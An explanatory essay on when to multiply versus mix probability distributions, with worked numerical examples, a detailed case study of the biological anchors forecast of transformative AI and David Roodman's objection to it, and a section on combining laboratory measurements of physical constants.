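# Multiplying or mixing probability distributions when estimates of one quantity disagree

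## Two ways to combine probability distributions

A probability distribution describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity by spreading a total probability of one over the values the quantity might take. For a continuous quantity, such as the mass of a particle or the date of a future event, the distribution has a density at each value, and the area under the density between two values is the probability that the true value lies between them. Scientists and forecasters often have several distributions for one quantity, each from a different experiment, model or person, and need a single distribution to publish or act on.

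Two common rules for combining probability distributions are multiplying and mixing. Multiplying takes the product of the densities at each value and rescales the result so that it totals one. Mixing takes a weighted average of the densities at each value, with weights that sum to one. If the inputs disagree, multiplying gives a narrow distribution somewhere between them, while mixing gives a broad one that keeps some probability near each. The difference drew attention in AI forecasting in 2020, when David Roodman objected that a well-known forecast of transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution) should have used multiplying instead of mixing. Both rules follow from elementary probability theory, but their derivations make different assumptions about where the distributions came from.

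### Multiplying and Bayes' rule

The prior is the distribution someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution that person should hold afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be for each possible value of the quantity. Bayes' rule connects them. With x for a possible value, E for the evidence and ∝ for "is proportional to",

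p(x | E) ∝ p(x) × p(E | x)

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to total one. *Bayesian Posteriors Without Bayes' Theorem* (2012) mentions averaging the prior and the likelihood as one alternative. Only the rescaled product agrees with the rules of conditional probability.

A further piece of evidence brings in a further factor, and the factor is simple if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true value is given, the error in one tells nothing about the error in another. For n such pieces,

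p(x | E₁, …, Eₙ) ∝ p(x) × p(E₁ | x) × … × p(Eₙ | x)

The independence required here is conditional, because useful evidence is hardly ever unconditionally independent. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) gives the example of two jurors who each notice something in the defendant's behaviour that points to guilt. Learning what one juror saw raises the probability of guilt, and so raises the probability that the other juror saw something incriminating too. Given guilt or innocence, this connection disappears and the two observations can be independent. But some connections remain. If one juror heard the first witness, another heard the second, and a third heard both, the third juror's evidence overlaps with that of each of the others whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a plain product would count the witness reports twice.

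*Conflations of Probability Distributions* (Hill, 2008) arrives at the same operation without mentioning priors. Hill takes independent random quantities, one for each input distribution, and shows that if they all turn out equal, their common value is distributed as the rescaled product of the densities. *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (Hill and Miller, 2010) describes this as a laboratory running the experiments side by side and recording a value only when the results nearly agree.

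### Removing a prior that the inputs share

Bayes' rule multiplies one prior by several likelihoods, but people usually have several posteriors instead. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) points out that although a posterior is the natural outcome of a Bayesian analysis, the problem of combining posteriors had received little attention.

The difficulty is that each posterior already contains the prior. If n analysts start from a common prior p(x) and the i-th reaches the posterior πᵢ(x), then πᵢ(x) is proportional to p(x) × p(Eᵢ | x). Multiplying all n posteriors therefore gives the n likelihoods, as it should, together with the prior raised to the n-th power. The prior belongs in the answer once, so n − 1 copies of it have to come out again:

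p(x | E₁, …, Eₙ) ∝ π₁(x) × … × πₙ(x) / p(x)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the formula Dietrich derives for a group whose members hold conditionally independent private information. Members don't need to describe their evidence, as long as each reports both a prior and a posterior. If they started from different priors, Dietrich divides each member's posterior by that member's prior and then multiplies once by a prior chosen for the group.

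Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a quicker argument for the correction. If no member of the group has learned anything, everyone still holds the prior, and the group should too. But the product of n copies of the prior is narrower than the prior (unless the prior is flat), and dividing by n − 1 copies restores the prior.

Dietrich's numerical example shows how much the combined probability can depend on the prior. Two jurors each think it 75% likely that the defendant is guilty, having started from the same prior and seen separate evidence. If the prior was 50%, their combined probability should be 90%. If it was 10%, both have seen strong evidence of guilt, and the combined probability should be 98.8%. If it was 75%, neither has learned anything that bears on guilt, and it should stay at 75%. If it was 90%, both have seen evidence of innocence, and it should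 fall to 50%. The jurors report 75% in every case, so someone who sees only their posteriors cannot tell which answer is right.

Researchers in machine learning use the same correction. The Bayesian committee machine combines the predictions of several models, each trained on its own portion of the data. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015) identifies the repeated division by the prior as the decisive difference between this method and a plain product. Because of this division, the combined prediction returns to the prior far from any data, instead of becoming confident where it has no evidence. Experimental physicists can avoid the issue by working in sequence. *Probability and Statistical Inference* describes a scheme in which the posterior from one experiment serves as the prior for the next, so the original prior enters only at the start.

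If the prior is flat, meaning it has the same density everywhere, the product of the posteriors is correct without dividing by the prior. Dividing by a constant changes nothing after rescaling.

### Mixing and the law of total probability

Mixing starts from a different situation. Suppose that there are several accounts of how the world works, H₁ to Hₙ, of which exactly one is true, and that each implies its own distribution for x. These are rival hypotheses. The law of total probability then gives the distribution for x as

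p(x) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × p(x | Hᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and P(Hᵢ) is the probability that hypothesis i is the true one. This is a weighted average of the densities, and the weights sum to one because the hypotheses exhaust the possibilities.

A parcel may be on the morning van, which comes at about ten, or the afternoon van, which comes at about four. Someone who does not know which should give each time the probability that the parcel is on that van. One o'clock, the average of the two times, is a poor guess because neither van is likely to come then.

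Statisticians call the rule Bayesian model averaging when they apply it to competing models of the same data. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) write the result as an average of the models' posteriors, each weighted by the probability of its model given the data. The usual alternative is to pick one model and proceed as though it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* that this leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than they seem. A mixture can also combine the opinions of several people, and is then called a linear pool. The corresponding multiplying method, the logarithmic pool, takes a weighted geometric average of the distributions and rescales it.

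When new evidence comes in, Bayes' rule turns a mixture of priors into a mixture of posteriors and changes the weights. *Combining Evidence*, a 2022 paper on the subject, proves that each component's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that the component assigned to the evidence. The update multiplies each hypothesis's distribution and weight by the likelihood of the evidence, but it never multiplies one hypothesis's distribution by another's.

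Multiplying distributions corresponds roughly to "and", and mixing them to "or". Multiplying suits the claim that two pieces of evidence both hold, while mixing suits the claim that one account or another is true. Tarantola and Mosegaard define "and" and "or" operations on probability distributions in *Mathematical Basis for Physical Inference*, and *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data* (2018) uses the same words for products and mixtures of statistical models. The 2018 review also notes that a product can be sharper than any of its inputs, whereas a mixture is never sharper than its sharpest component.

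### A worked example

Let x be the date of some future event. Source A's distribution is centred on 2032 and source B's on 2044. Both are normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 3 years. About 95% of a normal distribution's probability lies within two standard deviations of its mean, so A covers roughly 2026 to 2038 and B roughly 2038 to 2050. Assume for now that no shared prior needs removing and that the mixture gives A and B equal weight.

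The table gives the densities at five dates, in per cent per year. The product column is A's density times B's, rescaled to total one. The mixture column is the average of A's and B's densities.

| Date | Source A | Source B | Product | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 13.3 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 2035 | 8.1 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 2038 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| 2041 | 0.15 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
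| 2044 | 0.004 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

At 2038 the product has about ten times the density that either source gave it. This follows from treating both sources as sound. If the true date is 2038, A and B have each missed by two standard deviations, which is unlikely. If the true date is 2032, A is exactly right and B has missed by four standard deviations, a combination about 55 times less probable. Hill and Miller similarly defend the narrowness of the product because, if both measurements are equally valid, the truth probably lies where the two distributions overlap.

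For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the product is again normal, with

mean = (m₁/σ₁² + m₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Precision is one over the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For any number of inputs, the product's precision is the sum of the input precisions, and its mean is the average of the input means weighted by precision. In the example, the mean is 2038 and the variance is 9/2 = 4.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 years.

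For a mixture with weights w₁ and w₂,

mean = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

variance = w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)²

With more than two inputs, the last term of the variance becomes the weighted average of the squared distances between the input means and the overall mean. Here the mean is again 2038, but the variance is 9 + 144/4 = 45, for a standard deviation of 6.7 years. The mixture is not normal, since it has peaks near 2032 and 2044 and a trough at its mean, 2038. Hill and Miller object that averaging normal distributions generally produces more than one peak. That is a little too strong. The input means here are four standard deviations apart, but an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

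The product and the mixture have the same mean but very different spreads. The product puts 95% of its probability between about 2034 and 2042. Sources A and B each give that range about 27%, so any mixture of them does too. The mixture's central 95% runs from about 2027 to 2049. The chance of the event by the start of 2032 is 25% under the mixture and about 0.2% under the product.

Disagreement widens the mixture but not the product, because only the mixture's variance depends on the distance between m₁ and m₂. If A and B had both centred on 2038, the mixture's standard deviation would have been 3 years instead of 6.7, while the product's would still have been 2.1. Rescaling hides the disagreement in the product. Before rescaling, the area under the product curve is 55 times smaller than it would be if A and B agreed, but dividing by that area makes the total 1 in either case.

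Mixing two identical distributions returns the same distribution, so agreement between the inputs does not reduce the uncertainty. Hill regards this as natural for expert opinions but unsuitable for independent experiments, where a second laboratory's replication should reduce it. The mean of an equal mixture also does not depend on how precise each input is. If A had half the variance of B, perhaps because it drew on twice as many trials, the product would centre on 2036, but the mean of the equal mixture would stay at 2038.

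A shared prior would change the product further. *Transductive Log Opinion Pool of Gaussian Process Experts* (2015) gives the correction for normal distributions, which is to add the precisions of the n posteriors and subtract the prior's precision n − 1 times. If A and B both started from a prior centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 6 years, the corrected product would centre on about 2036.3, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. It would be slightly wider than the plain product and further from 2050 because it would count the prior only once.

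The two rules also respond differently to the passage of time. Suppose the event has not happened by the start of 2038. The chance of that was 2.3% under A and 97.7% under B. The updating rule in *Combining Evidence* changes the mixture's weights from 50:50 to 2.3:97.7, which in effect drops source A and moves the median date for the event to 2044. Someone who had multiplied the distributions would instead discard the half of the product that lies before 2038. The remaining half still relies on both sources and has a median of about mid-2039.

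Both rules apply to distributions about the same quantity, so sharing a quantity does not determine whether to multiply or mix them. Hill and Miller present multiplication as a method for experiments that measure "the same unknown quantity". For mixing, Stata's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*, part of the manual for a statistics program, requires the quantity to have the same interpretation across all the models. There is a single unknown x both in Bayes' rule, where several pieces of evidence bear on it, and in the law of total probability, where several hypotheses assign different probabilities to it. Knowing that A and B date the same event is therefore not enough to determine whether the standard deviation should be 2.1 years or 6.7.

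## The dispute over the biological anchors forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, mixed six distributions for the amount of computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of the day. Cotra then used the mixture to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. David Roodman reviewed a draft and objected to the mixing. Whether he was right depends on what the six distributions represent.

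### Six anchors for one quantity

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She used human brains, the human genome and the evolution of animals to estimate how much computation it takes to produce intelligence, and turned each estimate into a hypothesis, or anchor. She measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and assumed the architectures of 2020 plus two to five years of engineering effort.

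Three of the anchors, which carry most of the weight, treat a transformative model as a much larger version of existing neural networks. For these Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the stretch of running that corresponds to a second of human thought. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and she centred it on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model; α is about 0.8. (The formula multiplies quantities, which is a different operation from multiplying densities.)

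H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must run, in subjective time, before training provides a signal of whether it is doing better or worse. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, divided the range into three bands that each span a factor of 1,000, and made each band an anchor.

The case for a short horizon is that a model learning to predict text or code gets feedback almost at once, and its skills may carry over to longer tasks. Human approval can also stand in for distant results, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. The case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Existing training methods were far less efficient. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, needed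 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. Evolution selected animals for fast learning over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to learn quickly might need feedback on the same timescale. Cotra thought a medium horizon most likely, because shortcuts might reduce a long one by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

The Genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the number of parameters near 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that engineers could do the same. Mouse genomes are about as large as human ones, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build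 such a model.

For the Lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the median by a factor of 1,000, partly because AI models need much more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already processed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the Evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

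| Anchor | What determines the cost | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short Horizon | Large network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium Horizon | Large network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long Horizon | Large network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
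| Evolution | All ancestral brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the Evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She thought it 90% likely that the Evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and 80% likely that the Long Horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would. The difference is Evolution's 10% weight. She assigned a total of 65% to the four anchors requiring the least compute, which left 15% of the 80% for Long Horizon.

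Before mixing the distributions, Cotra adjusted them because no company had yet trained a transformative model. She removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and a diminishing share between there and 10²⁷ FLOP. The Lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, which moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, and the Short Horizon anchor lost about 10%. She also gave the two anchors less weight because of these losses. Together, these steps roughly amount to a Bayesian update of the mixture.

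### From computation to dates

To get dates, Cotra forecast how much computation a developer could afford in each year. If Cᵢ is the requirement under anchor i, and Aᵢ(t) is the largest affordable training run in year t after allowing for better algorithms, then

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(t))

where the wᵢ are the weights in the table. Each anchor thus implies its own distribution over years, and the forecast mixes them. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Spending would grow until it reached a ceiling of 1% of GDP. The "none of these" row adds nothing to the sum, because she assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

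According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every anchor except Evolution gives at least a 50% chance by 2060 on its own. Evolution reaches 50% only around 2090 and then levels off. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, gives the combined result as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, which allowed for considerations outside the model. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

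### Roodman's objection

Roodman reviewed an earlier draft in April 2020, three months before the version described here. The draft gave weight to several frameworks that contradict one another, an approach he called ecumenical. This expressed uncertainty about which framework to use as well as about the numbers within each. He found the approach pragmatic and humble, but he thought that in principle all the frameworks measure the same thing, and that averaging them discards the requirement that they agree. Someone with several uncertain measurements of one value would multiply the distributions and rescale the product.

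He acknowledged that the product of two normal distributions that barely overlap can lie between them, where both assign little probability, and explained that it centres on the least unlikely value given both.

Roodman made the mathematical point to support a more informal exercise, which was to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks and see whether one of them, or a new one built from several, was better than the others. He did not want Cotra to multiply her curves mechanically.

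### What multiplication would have done

The Lifetime and Evolution anchors are a convenient test because Cotra gives both a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose they are normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP respectively. Their product is then centred on 10³⁴ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. The last column of the table mixes the two anchors in the ratio of their weights in the report, one to two. All these results are approximate, because Cotra's actual curves lean towards each other and include further uncertainties.

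| Training cost | Lifetime | Evolution | Product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10³⁰ FLOP | 73% | 1% | 13% | 25% |
| 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ FLOP | 26% | 26% | 74% | 26% |
| Above 10³⁸ FLOP | 1% | 73% | 13% | 49% |

The product puts 74% of its probability in a range to which the Lifetime and Evolution anchors each give 26%. Its centre, 10³⁴ FLOP, is ten million times the Lifetime median and one ten-millionth of the Evolution median. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP is possible, and there is an argument for a similar figure in the Medium Horizon anchor, based on feedback and the scaling of neural networks. But the product is centred on 10³⁴ only because that is halfway between the Lifetime and Evolution medians on a logarithmic scale.

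If the Short and Long Horizon anchors have equal spreads, their product centres on about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of the Medium Horizon anchor, even though both anchors exclude a medium horizon. The Short Horizon anchor can reach that figure only if the remaining inputs, such as model size and the amount of data needed, make training require at least 100 times more compute than Cotra's median. The Long Horizon anchor can reach it only if the same inputs make training require at least 100 times less compute than the median, and the inputs cannot do both.

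Shared inputs would be a problem for multiplication even if the anchors were pieces of evidence. Five of the six use Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation, and the Evolution anchor shares her assumptions about how artificial designs compare with natural ones. If the brain performs ten times more computation than she thought, the three horizon anchors all rise by a factor of about 100, and the Lifetime and Genome anchors by about ten. The anchors' errors are therefore not conditionally independent. If each anchor had a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, multiplying all six as though their errors were independent would cut it to two. The chance of a requirement below 10³¹ FLOP would then be about 6%, against 26% for Cotra's weighted mixture with the same spreads, and most of that extra confidence would come from counting the same guesses several times.

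### The replies

When the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, several readers defended Cotra. One thought she was estimating the chance that the first achievable transformative AI will look like A, the chance that it will look like B, and so on. The short-horizon and long-horizon descriptions cannot both fit that first system, so this reader saw no reason to require them to agree. The reader added that multiplying would be correct if the anchors were different sources of information about the necessary and sufficient conditions for transformative AI. A second commenter agreed and supposed that Roodman must object to giving probabilities to conflicting models at all, though his review does not make so broad an objection.

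Another commenter suggested that Cotra's method could count as Bayesian model averaging. The structure is the same, but in statistics the weights usually depend largely on data. Cotra set hers by judgement, and the only data that explicitly affected them was the absence of transformative models in 2020. This makes the weights easier to dispute, but it is not a reason to multiply the component distributions.

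In a further reply, a commenter argued that Cotra did not present the anchors as all-things-considered estimates. She could have divided the Evolution figure by some factor to account for human-directed training being more efficient than natural selection. Because she didn't, the commenter concluded that she regarded the figure as a soft upper bound. Holden Karnofsky defends the whole method along similar lines in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

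The description fits the Evolution anchor fairly well. Cotra believed that engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for what her count omitted. The description fits the Lifetime anchor badly, because she raised that anchor by a factor of 1,000 to make it as plausible as she could.

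A real upper bound should be treated differently from either anchor in the example above, because it is a reason to doubt values above 10⁴¹ FLOP but not to favour values near it. Applying Bayes' rule would multiply the rest of the forecast by a factor that stays close to one up to the bound and then falls. Cotra's 10% weight rests on her separate judgement that there is a one in ten chance that the Long Horizon anchor's compute is too little and the Evolution anchor's is enough.

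### Are the anchors exclusive and exhaustive?

The forum's main defence works only if at most one anchor can be true. Cotra's wording largely ensures this, because each weight is her probability that the *minimum* computation required roughly follows the distribution that the anchor predicts. If training with a short horizon is enough, slower methods that use more computation may well work too, but only one method can require the least.

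The three horizon anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, can be averaged without this device. They are bands of a single unknown, H, and averaging over the possible values of an unknown is just the law of total probability. Cotra admits that she drew the boundaries somewhat arbitrarily. A real task may involve skills with many horizons, and the report includes a simple model of how these might combine, in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years. Small disagreements about training can therefore move someone from one anchor to another, but a given task still has one effective horizon.

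The Genome anchor is less distinct, because Cotra found it more believable as an estimate of how much long-horizon data an ordinary network needs than as a prediction that engineers will design something like a genome. Read that way, it is a variant of the long-horizon view that requires less compute. She also says in a footnote that any training run whose compute falls squarely within an anchor's distribution would count as a success for that anchor, whatever the method. This brings the list of anchors closer to exhaustive, since it can cover unforeseen methods. But the distributions overlap, so a run using 3 × 10³³ FLOP might count for both Genome and Medium Horizon. Under the footnote's reading, the weights are more like a way to draw one subjective curve than like probabilities of separate accounts. The list also has a "none of these" row at the high-compute end but no matching row at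 the low end.

Roodman's reading is most plausible for the Lifetime and Evolution anchors. A growing human brain performs some amount of computation, and so did all the brains in our ancestry. These facts are compatible, and a forecaster might learn from both. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, presents the anchors as different angles on the forecast, much as Roodman did.

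But Cotra drew the Evolution curve by assuming that evolution was the most informative anchor, which she doubted, and she made the corresponding assumption for the Lifetime curve. Only one anchor can be the most informative, so the curves are alternatives to be mixed rather than separate pieces of evidence to be multiplied. To multiply, she would have needed likelihoods, meaning how probable the biological facts would be if training required 10³⁰ FLOP, 10³⁴ FLOP and so on. Nobody in the exchange proposed any, and it is hard to see how to estimate them.

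### If any route is enough, or all are necessary

One forum commenter raised possibilities that neither multiplying nor mixing covers. If the anchors give dates for passing several thresholds, and passing any one is enough for transformative AI, the forecast should be the distribution of the earliest date. If AI has to pass them all, the forecast should be the distribution of the latest date.

With independent dates and Fᵢ(t) for the probability of passing threshold i by year t, the formulas are

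P(any by t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t))

P(all by t) = F₁(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

The second formula multiplies cumulative probabilities, not densities, so it doesn't pull the answer towards the middle. For Lifetime and Evolution, the smaller of the two compute requirements has a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP, almost the same as Lifetime alone, and the larger has a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The choice matters a great deal when there are many thresholds. If each of the five anchors other than Evolution gave a 50% chance by 2060, a mixture of them would also give 50%. If the five were independent, the chance would be 97% if any one were enough and 3% if all were necessary. In practice, their shared inputs would make the dates rise and fall together, which would bring both figures closer to 50%.

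Cotra's weights already refer to the method that works with the least compute, so taking the earliest date across her anchors would apply the minimum twice. The formula would suit someone who treated the anchors as the compute requirements of separate research programmes, each sure to succeed eventually. The commenter also mentioned combining the approaches by sampling. A forecaster could simulate many possible worlds, randomly choose which routes are open in each, and record the earliest date among the open routes.

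### Roodman's single model

Roodman favoured a framework with two levels of training, a proposal that does not depend on his arithmetic. At the inner level, a neural network adjusts its parameters, or an animal learns as it matures. At the outer level, researchers try different designs, or evolution produces different animals. Each step of the outer process is one complete run of the inner process, which may involve huge numbers of small updates.

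In the simplest version, the total compute is the number of outer steps times the compute for each inner run. In Cotra's unadjusted figures, a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution takes 10⁴¹, so evolution used as much compute as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes (although most of the ancestors had tiny brains). The Lifetime and Evolution anchors then become two ends of a range rather than rival hypotheses. Researchers need about one inner run if they already have a good enough design, and 10¹⁷ if they have to repeat the whole of evolution's search. The open question is how much of that search they can skip, and experiments on AI design could provide evidence about this.

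This is an advantage over a list of anchors, even though the anchors should not be multiplied. A unified model can also use a shared input once, whereas a product of six curves would use it five times. But its forecast could be as broad as Cotra's or broader, because it would average over the possible numbers of outer steps, which could span many orders of magnitude. A forecaster who adopts a single framework also has nothing to fall back on if that framework is wrong.

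Cotra's report does some of the reconciling that Roodman asked for. In assessing the Lifetime anchor, she worked out that it fits the neural network formula only if a transformative model needs just 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of a few seconds, or if researchers find a way to learn from far less data than the trends imply. She thought both unlikely, which is partly why she gave the anchor a weight of 5%. The Long Horizon anchor already partly captures Roodman's two levels, since it involves training a model that has its own way of learning new skills.

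### The forecast since 2020

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records. Marius Hobbhahn later published his own version of the forecast in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His best guess doubled the weight on Lifetime to 10% and cut Genome from 10% to 1% and Evolution from 10% to 3%. The three anchors requiring the least compute together kept the 35% that Cotra gave them. He made larger changes to other assumptions. He assumed a model somewhat smaller than the brain, while Cotra assumed one ten times larger than the brain, and he assumed algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years.

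In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve through ever larger amounts of computation, and attributes most of the error in her dates to underestimated algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson, which added AI's contribution to its own development and gave a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Crox put the actual figure at 10.7. Better algorithms had multiplied the value of each FLOP by about 3 a year, while the forecasts had assumed 1.3. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

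Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference. He argues that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that a forecast using only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days (Medium Horizon) comes out almost the same. Cotra's weights are consistent with this. The anchors that require less compute than Medium Horizon hold 35% of the weight, and adding Medium Horizon brings the total to 65%, so the mixture's median falls near the middle of that anchor. The product of the six anchors also centres near there. Multiplying instead of mixing would have changed Cotra's spread much more than her median, and the narrower spread would have given even less probability to the early dates that many forecasters now take seriously.

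His verdict on individual anchors is less well supported. He considers the shortest horizon ruled out because measurements by the research organisation METR show that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through tasks that take hours. But METR measures the length of task a system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a system needs during training before feedback is useful. A model trained mainly on short-horizon feedback might complete long tasks, and Cotra listed this kind of generalisation among the reasons to take short horizons seriously. Progress on METR's measure could therefore be evidence for the Short Horizon anchor.

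The computation already used in training is better evidence. Alexander puts GPT-3's training at 10²³ FLOP. Growth by a factor of 10.7 a year for six years would bring the largest runs of 2026 to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the Lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet nobody has trained a model that meets Cotra's standard for transformative, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In a mixture, Lifetime should lose more than half its weight relative to the anchors with higher requirements, and Short Horizon should lose some too. The expected requirement has therefore risen since 2020, but the expected date has moved closer because computation grew much faster than Cotra assumed.

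Faster growth also makes the choice between the anchors matter less. The medians of Short and Long Horizon are seven orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap would take almost 13 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, but about seven years at 10.7 times a year.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the favourable assessment, arguing that estimating the computation required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's recalculation shows that a model of this kind can give a date close to present expectations once the growth rates are right, but this does not refute the charge, because those expectations could also be mistaken. No one can observe the actual requirement until someone trains a transformative model.

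## Measurements of physical constants that agree and that clash

Laboratory measurements of a physical constant meet the conditions for multiplying much better than Cotra's anchors do. The constant has one true value, each laboratory reports a result with a standard deviation, and the laboratories usually work separately with different equipment. If their errors are independent and the stated standard deviations are right, multiplying the distributions is correct, given a flat prior. Hill and Miller wrote their paper for this case and call the rescaled product a conflation.

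### The argument for conflation

Suppose two laboratories both report 10.0 ± 0.2, where 0.2 is the standard deviation. Mixing the two distributions leaves the standard deviation at 0.2, while multiplying them reduces it to 0.14. Hill and Miller justify the smaller figure by the total number of measurements. If one laboratory makes 50 measurements and another makes 100, the combined 150 valid measurements should determine the constant better than either set alone.

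For normal errors, the centre of the product, which lies closer to the more precise result, is also the answer from weighted least squares, the standard way to average measurements in physics. That method picks the value m that minimises

(m − m₁)²/σ₁² + (m − m₂)²/σ₂²

The product's density at m is proportional to e raised to minus half this sum, so the product peaks at the m that minimizes the sum. Physicists who average by least squares are therefore, in effect, multiplying distributions. Conflation extends this to distributions of other shapes. For example, if one laboratory's distribution rules out negative values, so does the product.

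Hill and Miller reject mixing and also reject averaging the data, which takes the distribution of (X₁ + X₂)/2 for independent results X₁ and X₂. They object to averaging partly because its variance can never exceed the larger of the two input variances, although results that differ a lot should sometimes leave more uncertainty. The same objection applies to conflation, since disagreement does not widen a product of normal distributions.

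### Losing as little information as possible

Hill and Miller also give a formal argument based on Shannon information. The Shannon information of an event is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit and an event with probability 1/8 carries three. If two independent results both fall in a set of values A, their information adds up to −log₂(P₁(A) × P₂(A)). Under a single summary distribution Q, the same event carries −log₂ Q(A). The loss from using the summary is the difference:

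loss(A) = log₂ [Q(A) / (P₁(A) × P₂(A))]

Hill and Miller look for the Q whose largest loss, over all possible sets A, is smallest. They show that the largest losses occur on very small sets, so only the ratio of Q's density to the product of the input densities matters. Because Q must total one, lowering the ratio at one value raises it at another. The largest ratio is therefore smallest when the ratio is the same everywhere, which makes Q the rescaled product.

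Suppose the constant can only be *a* or *b*, and one laboratory assigns *a* a probability of 80% while the other assigns it 60%. Define the loss as the sum of the two laboratories' log losses minus the log loss of the combined distribution. Multiplying the distributions and normalizing gives *a* a probability of 86%, and the loss is 0.84 bits whether the true value is *a* or *b*. Averaging them gives *a* a probability of 70%, and the loss is 0.54 bits if the true value is *a* and 1.9 bits if it is *b*.

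The theorem assumes that the two results are independent and that both reported distributions are correct, which are the assumptions most often in doubt. The information from the two results adds up only because they are independent. The theorem shows that the product is a good summary when both assumptions hold, but it provides no way to check that the reported distributions are correct.

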